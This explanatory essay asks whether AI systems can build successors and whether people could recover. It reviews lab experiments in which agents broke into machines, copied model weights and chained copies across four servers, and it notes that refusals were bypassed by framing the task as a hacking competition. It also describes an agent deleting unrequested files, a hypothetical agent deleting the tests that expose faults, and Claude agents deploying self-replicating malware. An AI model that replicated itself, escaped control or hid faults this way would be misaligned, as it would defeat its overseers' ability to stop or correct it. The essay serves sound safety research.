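# Could an AI system create its own successor, and could people recover if it did?

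## What would it mean for an AI system to create its own successor?

An AI system creates a successor when it makes a new or altered AI system that differs from it in ability or behaviour. AI companies already use their own AI systems for a growing share of this work. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that this trend, taken far enough, points to a system that could design and develop its successor without human involvement. They added that no such system existed yet and that the outcome was not inevitable. Mathematicians and computer scientists have thought about this prospect since the 1940s, because a machine that can build a better machine might start a chain that people can neither follow nor stop.

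### Weights, training and compute

Most current AI systems are built around a model, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that multiplies and adds them. Training sets the weights. A computer feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and scored tasks so that it follows instructions and solves problems. People don't write the weights by hand and can't yet tell from them everything a model will do.

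Running a model means loading the finished weights into the memory of suitable chips and giving the model an input. The weights normally stay fixed while the model runs, so a developer can run thousands of copies of the same file at once. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on guarded servers, and their customers send in text and get text back.

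An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. A controlling program passes the model's output to a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, and returns the result to the model as new input, repeating this until the task ends.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 3,000 years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a little over three weeks on 50,000 such chips at full speed. Running the finished model takes far less hardware, often a single server with a handful of chips.

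Better methods reduce the compute needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that compute. One simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

### Copying, altering and training anew

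A hypothetical software company uses an agent named Alder to fix bugs in its code. Alder's weights are in a large file on a server with eight chips. A folder next to that file holds Alder's instructions, its tools and the program that controls it.

To make an identical copy of itself, Alder needs a way to read its weights file, with or without permission, and a second machine with enough memory to hold the model. It has to send the file across, install the software that runs the model, copy the folder, start the new system and check that it works. It can do all this without understanding its own weights. For the copy to last, somebody must also keep paying for the machine or fail to notice what is running on it. Setting up a running copy in this way is called self-replication. The copy has the same skills and faults as Alder, so it is no more capable.

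The main constraint is access to the model's weights. If the company only rented the use of Alder's model from a developer, Alder would have no weights file to copy, however skilled it was. It could open more sessions on the developer's servers, but the developer could close them. It could also download an open-weight model and give it Alder's instructions and tools. That would be a different system because it would run on a different model, and it might be weaker.

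The least demanding ways to alter an existing model leave its weights unchanged. Alder could rewrite its standing instructions, add a tool that searches old fault reports, or change the controlling program so that it attempts each repair five times and keeps the best. These changes require only permission to edit a few files. Further training changes the weights, so Alder needs access to them (or to a developer's service that trains them for customers), a set of examples or an automatic way of scoring answers, and usually more memory than running the model takes, because the training program has to store corrections alongside the weights. Alder also needs a test that can show whether the altered version is better or just different. Further training produces a second weights file, and the old one remains unless somebody deletes it. An altered version can be a successor without being more capable.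 For example, a short period of further training can change which requests a model refuses while its skills stay about the same.

Training a more capable model from the start is a far larger task. The weights begin as random numbers, so Alder does not need its own weights file. It does need a great deal of data, a training program, a large number of chips for weeks or months, and either a bigger budget or a better method than the people who trained Alder had. Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments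 and other training that never fed directly into a public product. Alder would therefore need enough compute to run many failed experiments as well as the final training run, and the judgement to learn from the failures.

Human involvement in any of these procedures can range from approving every step to approving none. Researchers in China proposed a five-level scale for this in September 2026, as Owen Hughes reported in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and the AI system does more of it at higher levels.

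The word "self" is also ambiguous here. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and points out that today's agents are many instances that share the same training. For Alder, the answer depends on how it makes the successor. An identical copy has the same weights, instructions and tools. Further training keeps the instructions but changes the weights. A model that Alder trained from random weights might inherit nothing from Alder except the effects of Alder's choices about data and method.

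### From self-reproducing machines to recursive self-improvement

The distinction between copying and improving is older than modern AI. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a reservoir full of floating elementary parts of about a dozen kinds. He asked whether someone could assemble some of them into a machine that would build exact copies of itself, and he showed how.

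His design has a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives, and a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it. A control mechanism runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the duplicate description into the new machine, and releases it. The whole assembly reproduces when it is given a description of itself. That description covers only the constructor, the copier and the control mechanism. It does not have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress, because the copier duplicates the description separately.

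Copying a weights file resembles the copier's role in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, but he wanted to explain something harder. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he considered self-replication alone trivial, since crystals achieve it without becoming more complex. He was puzzled by a conflict between two seemingly obvious observations. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that makers are always more complicated than their products. Yet living things have descended from much simpler ancestors.

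He dealt with the conflict by proposing a threshold. In lectures given in December 1949 and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he argued that machines below a certain size can make only simpler machines, while larger ones can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, a process that "can become explosive". He put the threshold somewhere in the millions of elementary parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate of it and no proper definition of complexity.

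Von Neumann's construction does not explain where a better design would come from. The constructor can build a machine larger than itself, but only if it is first given a suitably large description. He noted that arbitrary changes to the description behave like mutations, which are usually lethal. Some changes do not prevent reproduction. If the description also covers an extra device, changing that part of the description results in a machine that still reproduces but makes a different by-product.

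In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could "design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. People who quote Good often leave out this condition, as Gizmodo reported. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), for example, ends its quotation just before the condition.

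Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, did more than anyone to spread the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and may have coined it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used it to define a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself. He thought such a system would probably pass the human level very quickly. By 2013 he treated the size of the returns from self-improvement as an open problem, and he sketched futures in which the process fizzles out, continues steadily at roughly the pace of economic growth, or accelerates explosively. His early picture of a program that understands and rewrites its own workings fits today's models only loosely, because most of their ability lies in weights that no one designed individually.

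### Automated research, acceleration and explosion

The phrase has since acquired several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology. Favaro and Clark reserve it for full automation. Other writers emphasize acceleration or feedback, even if people are still involved. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disagreement by defining narrower terms.

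On one definition, AI research becomes automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers after that point, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

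If a system's ability doubles every year, it grows fast but at a constant rate, so this does not count as acceleration. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, progress accelerates, and whether it explodes depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. If they are one year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If they are one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite on any date. No physical process reaches infinity, so the equations of an explosion could describe a real one only for a while.

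Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from machines that can design machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the process may stall because it lacks some input, such as compute, data or human labour. Whether an explosion happens then depends on whether each improvement helps with the next by more than the next has become harder.

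From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. A single successor that builds nothing further does not count. The process does not have to accelerate, so a chain of successors still counts if each improvement is smaller than the last.

### Recovery and irreversibility

Recovery means regaining the ability to stop, correct or replace every system descended from the one that went wrong. An outcome is irreversible if recovery is impossible, or so difficult or expensive that it will not happen.

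Suppose that a round of further training goes badly, and Alder starts deleting the tests that expose faults instead of repairing the faults. If Alder runs only on the company's own server, an engineer can stop it and restore the earlier weights file, and recovery may take an afternoon. But if Alder has already sent copies to rented machines in four countries, and one of them has trained a new model, switching off the original leaves the other systems running. Recovery here means regaining control over all of them, including the new model, even if it shares none of Alder's weights. People might regain full control and still face damage that nobody can undo.

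The argument that a loss of control would be irreversible starts from misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic notes that today's models rarely show it, but it could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Those who fear this outcome argue that people could by then no longer stop or correct every descendant of the system that first went wrong.

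The counterargument is that a successor needs computing power and abilities that an AI system may not have, and that people can monitor and limit. Anthropic itself says the supply of chips and energy could hold back progress, though it thinks this is unlikely. Salvaggio argues that models have improved at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but that this doesn't mean they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

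## Can AI systems already copy themselves?

AI systems have already made working copies of themselves in laboratory tests, when people told them to and put a suitable machine within reach. In the early experiments, from 2024 and 2025, researchers gave the system access to the machine where the copy would run. In the most demanding experiment, from May 2026, the system first had to break into another machine, and its copies then did the same. A 90% success rate in one experiment can show less ability than a 19% rate in another, because the amount of help the system received matters more than the percentage.

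### Copies in a place the system could already use

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete copies made by AI systems of themselves, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Neither was among the strongest models of its time. Each ran as an agent, controlled by a program that prompted it to plan three steps ahead. The researchers told each system to replicate itself on the computer it was using and then left it alone. They counted a trial as a success if it ended with a second system running separately from the first, with the same functions.

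The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five of ten. Ten trials are too few to show that one model was better than the other, but both systems succeeded too often for it to be luck. In three of its failed trials, the Llama system did not work out that a copy needs a running model of its own. It kept sending messages to a copy that could not answer, or started a dummy program in place of the model. In another failed trial, a system suspected that two programs were competing for the same network connection and shut down the one that ran its own model. Neither system refused the instruction in any trial.

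Pan and colleagues concluded that both systems had crossed a red line for AI safety. The task was easier than that phrase suggests, because the weights and the controlling program were in the folder where the system started, and the copy ran on the same computer. Switching off that computer would have stopped both the original and the copy. An earlier round of the experiment used compressed versions of the models on two computers on a local network, but the team moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

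The group made the task harder the next year. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems ten times each, with each system built on a different open-weight model. The copy now had to run in a separate software container, which behaves much like a second machine but shares the same physical server. To get the container, the system sent a login service an identifier and a password, both given in its instructions. It then had to transfer its files, install the software they needed, and start the model and the controlling program. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. At the end they sent the copy a greeting, and the trial counted only if the copy responded.

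Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Systems built on Mistral Large and on a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 succeeded in seven of ten trials, and one with about 14 billion weights, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.69), and no system that scored below about 39 made a working copy. This suggests that models gain the ability as their general skill improves, without being trained to replicate. Newer models are far more capable, so the 2025 rates probably understate what current models could do with the same help.

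### Tests of the separate skills

A system on the open internet would also have to find a machine, pay for it or break into it, and keep the copy running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure such skills. The tests cover obtaining the weights, obtaining compute, setting up a copy and keeping it running. In one task, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require of new customers. In another, it has to buy compute from a cloud provider. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and the model attempts each one separately, so no run goes through the whole process.

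The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A system's chance of replicating can be much lower than its 60% average over separate tasks, because it has to pass every stage in a row. If it has a 60% chance at each stage, it gets through four stages about 13% of the time and eight stages less than 2% of the time. A real system could improve these odds by retrying failed steps, but detection would worsen them. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, and they struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate without instructions.

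How capable a model appears also depends on how success is scored. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier RepliBench result for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model can meet that standard by succeeding in only 7% of its attempts. The measure is reasonable if failed attempts have no consequences, but poor if the first failure raises an alarm.

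In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate on their own and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. It called the combined case "speculative". The results conflict partly because the tasks differ. The Fudan researchers supplied the destination for the copy, whereas RepliBench also tests whether a model can obtain one, and a system could easily pass the first test and fail the second. But the results also conflict on setting up copies, which the institute found models weak at and the Fudan systems managed. The review does not cover the experiment most directly relevant to that stage.

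### Breaking in, copying and repeating

Air and colleagues carried out that experiment for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. They ran more than 1,000 trials and published the results in May 2026. Most trials used two connected software containers on a server with suitable chips. The first container held the agent, a set of model weights and the controlling program. The second container held a web application with one deliberate security flaw.

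The researchers gave the agent a single prompt that included the target's name and address, with instructions to take control of the machine, find its login details and install a working copy of the model there. They did not tell the agent what the flaw was, and nobody intervened after that. The open-weight models worked in pairs. The first agent broke in and then launched a second one to do the copying, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and the record of the break-in used up much of that limit. The researchers varied how much they told the second agent. In one version, it had to examine its own set-up and work out what to copy.

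Air and colleagues recorded whether each run completed eight steps, four for the break-in and four for the copying. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request. They tested separately whether the copy could go on to attack another machine.

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves in this experiment, because their weights stayed on their developers' servers. They instead copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Their runs were therefore not self-replication in the strict sense, but they measure whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself if it could reach its own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, but the Qwen model it installed succeeded in only 19% of its own runs against the same target. Three of the four Qwen models did copy themselves.

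The percentages below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Took control of target | Moved weights to target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 43 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
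| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 50 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 of 127 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

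The success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 in nine months, almost entirely because the newer models were better at moving the weights and getting the copy to run. Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, but it usually failed to move the weights, a file of about 119 gigabytes. Opus 4.5 moved them in most runs and often started the software that serves the model, but the model then rarely answered. Opus 4.6 overcame both problems. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 runs but never started the model. These results fit the UK institute's finding that models in 2025 were weak at setting up a copy, and they show that by early 2026 at least one model no longer was.

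Comparisons between the Claude and Qwen rows need more care, because the two groups used different controlling programs and only the Qwen models split the work between two agents. For Qwen3.5-122B, the largest loss came at the handover between agents. It took control of the target in 30 runs but launched the second agent in only 15 of them. A better controlling program might recover some of the lost runs, as Air and colleagues did not try to optimise theirs.

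Refusals also lowered the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, so it left a working copy in only 15% of all runs, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. The Qwen models refused inconsistently. For example, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time with the first target, never with the second and 78% of the time with the third. The researchers could get around the refusals by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

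#### The chain across four machines

To test whether copies could also copy themselves, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed a copy, and set that copy against a new target with a different flaw. It succeeded in 9% of runs. A copy from that round succeeded in 6% of runs against a third set of targets. The fall from 19% to 9% to 6% does not mean that copying degraded the model, because the weights were the same each time, the targets differed, and the share of runs in which the agent took control of the target rose.

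If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three rounds at these rates. A real agent could keep trying, but one that succeeds 6% of the time would need about 17 attempts for each new copy. To spread, each copy would have to make more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shut it down.

The researchers then removed the saved states. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its own weights and controlling program there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. Each target had a different flaw, and the prompt contained no instructions for exploiting any of them. The three rounds of copying took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was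 working when the researchers ended the experiment.

That is one completed chain, so it shows that the whole process can work but gives no success rate. The researchers had also set up the name "target-1" on every machine to point to the next machine in the chain, so no copy had to find its next target.

#### How much the Palisade result shows

Air and colleagues built the targets to be weak. Each had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the defences that companies normally use, such as software that limits repeated requests or detects intruders. Each application stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The researchers gave the agent the target's location, and the target had chips that could run the model. Machines with such chips are still scarce, and the researchers think that finding reachable, exploitable ones would be the main bottleneck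 outside the laboratory. The researchers also told the models to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would try it unprompted.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an agent could break into a well-defended server, but stronger evidence about what it could do after a break-in. The agent had to move a very large file between machines, install real software and get a real model to answer, and the artificial flaw did not make any of that easier. A model as capable as Opus 4.6 can complete these steps if it has the weights and a suitable machine, which was open to doubt before 2026. By the time these results appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped treating replication as a trigger for extra safeguards.

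### Smaller models and cheaper devices

Other researchers have built a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help, using an AI model that does not come from a company such as Anthropic. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

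In the newest experiment, conducted for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (October 2026) tested whether much smaller models could spread across household devices that connect to the internet. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can already complete many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

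*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of the tests. In the first, researchers split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. This showed that cheap hardware could run such a model, but didn't test whether the model could get onto that hardware by itself. In the second test, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an agent on one. The agent had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No smaller model completed the process.

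Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the other machines did not ask for a password. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the tests did leave out some security steps, and Zhou and Freeman call the tests simplified. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, the systems on the captured machines did not direct the spread, and switching off the controlling model would have stopped it.

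This test had no password to get past, so it resembles the Fudan studies more than Palisade's. It goes beyond both in that the agent had to look for the other machines. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even if the forecast is correct, a small model would only have matched GLM-5.2 on unlocked machines.

One of their results involved improvement as well as copying. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same, but a later copy with better notes is more capable at this task than the original. It is therefore a successor, but only in the limited sense that an agent that rewrites its own instructions is one.

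### Is this more than an ordinary program can do?

Computers routinely copy files, and worms have copied themselves for decades without AI. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". The Fudan studies partly support this objection. Pan and colleagues listed five steps a person would take to copy one of their systems: log in, install the software, check the weights, start the model and start the controlling program. A competent programmer could write a short script that would do this every time, whereas the best systems in that study succeeded seven times in ten. AI agents can also write conventional malware. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Claude agents with competing tasks used self-replicating programs against one another in an Anthropic test.

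A script works only in conditions its author foresaw, whereas an agent can read an error message and try something else. In one Fudan trial, the system based on Mistral Large had to work out how to start the model on the new machine. Its first command failed because the computer could not find the program. The system corrected a setting, but the next command failed because it had guessed the wrong file. It opened that file, identified the mistake, searched the other folders and found the right one.

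Pan and colleagues labelled every obstacle in the records of such trials. A system based on Llama 3.3 got past about 90% of them. Mistral Large got past about twice as large a share as Mistral Nemo, a smaller model from the same company, which never made a working copy. The researchers also made copying harder for a system based on Qwen2.5-72B by removing software from the destination, occupying the network connections the system needed or leaving too little disk space. The system installed the missing tools, shut down services that were in its way and deleted files that were already on the destination. Nobody had told it to delete anything, so the flexibility that helps an agent replicate can also do damage.

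Palisade's agents also adapted. Given the same prompt, they exploited different flaws and chose several ways of moving the weights. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, recognised that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them from the internet instead of copying them from the first machine. Blocking transfers between the two machines would not have stopped those runs.

So the objection is only partly right. If a script's author knew the target in advance, the script would probably be faster and more reliable than any of the agents in these experiments. An agent has the advantage on machines that nobody has described to it, though the evidence for this comes from a small number of easy targets. Adaptation was also unreliable until recently, as GPT-5's 47 failures show.

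Some agents are even easier to copy. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that agents such as OpenClaw consist of a few text files and an open-source program that uses a model running elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the text files, which any script could do. But the copy depends on outside resources, and if it uses a company's model, the company can cut it off.

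A copy that carries its own weights avoids that dependence but is much larger. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, did not think it was currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate this way. The objection is weaker for small models. Qwen3.6-27B, which completed the chain across four machines, has less than a quarter as many weights as the model that Opus 4.6 copied.

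## How much of the work of building a better AI system can AI do?

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, and it can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled researcher. People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust, and no AI system has yet designed and trained a leading model by itself. In November 2026, an outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, probably mostly because of AI. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence that the evaluator found most informative.

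Copying a model requires no new ideas, but improving one usually does. Suppose a team wants a model that is better at mathematics. It first chooses a question to study, such as whether the order of the training problems matters. It then designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models on the same problems but giving one the easy problems first. Somebody has to write the code, keep the training running, and judge whether the difference in the results is real and will hold for a much larger model. AI does much more of the work in some of these steps than in others.

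Much of the public data on them comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay. Anthropic sells the models the essay describes, so it has a reason to make them look good, although it also argued there that the world should have the option to pause their development.

### Writing code and running training

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The true share may be higher than Anthropic's figure, because the company's records miss some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that other software generates.

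Engineers are also merging more code. The daily amount per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that productivity has almost certainly risen by less than that, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. An engineer with eight times the output may have solved the same problems with more code, or solved problems that were hardly worth the trouble before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done the work, so Claude did not save the company four years of anyone's time.

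Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. Because it would have missed the rest, there is still a case for human review, which the company says has become a bottleneck.

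Running training means keeping a program going on many chips and finding out quickly why it has stopped. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while such work usually takes two to three days.

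Anthropic chose that example, but its broader records suggest the same improvement. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model scored the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. That model may overlook the same errors as the agent. A person also set the task in these sessions and could step in, so the figure is weak evidence of how long Claude could keep a training run going alone.

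### Running and designing experiments

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The code must still pass the same checks for correctness. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as a researcher would. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

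The speedup in Anthropic's test depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code for a real training run leaves much less, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory behind the Gemini models, reported a more realistic case in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve agent made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened training as a whole by 1%. Anthropic's test is better evidence of the difference between models, since every model started from the same code.

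The test also suits AI unusually well because the model gets quick feedback on whether each attempt worked. A second experiment left more of the work to the agents. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

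Success was measured by how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, a method that raised the strong model to 70% would have recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97%.

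The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, though, and used about $18,000 of compute, while two people working a normal week have about 80 hours between them. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. And the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation for building a successor this way, because researchers run small experiments when large ones cost too much, and a small experiment is useful only if it predicts what will happen at full scale.

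### Choosing problems and judging results

To measure how well its models make research decisions, Anthropic looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's next step sent the work off course. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better.

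The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. Anthropic had chosen moments at which the researcher did badly, so this result does not show that Mythos Preview makes better decisions than the company's researchers. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

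How often a model would beat a researcher overall depends on how often researchers go wrong. If the 64% and 20% figures held for all decisions, the model would do better 42% of the time when half of a researcher's decisions were detours, but only 24% of the time when one in ten were. The real proportion is unknown. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is still informative because both models were tested on the same moments.

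Picking the next step in a session is also a smaller decision than picking a problem. Anthropic compares the range of tasks to the stages of a career. A new employee fixes a button that someone else reported as broken, an experienced one works out why a network is slow, and the most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in judgement when choosing goals.

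METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, published newer evidence on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. It updates METR's "time horizon" measure, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model can complete half of the time. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

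METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, the models had to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

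Designing an evaluation is a normal part of AI research, so that failure is directly relevant. Scoring philosophical arguments is further from a researcher's work, but like some research decisions, it has no answer that a program can check. The tests covered only public models, and companies have stronger ones.

The way developers train models helps to explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may be hard to define or take a long time to confirm. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability, and traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at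 length before answering. The three included an index of mathematics tests and METR's time horizon, so the finding may not extend to judgement.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

A model that writes most of a company's code may still have little effect on how quickly the company produces better models. The simplest way to find out is to ask the staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

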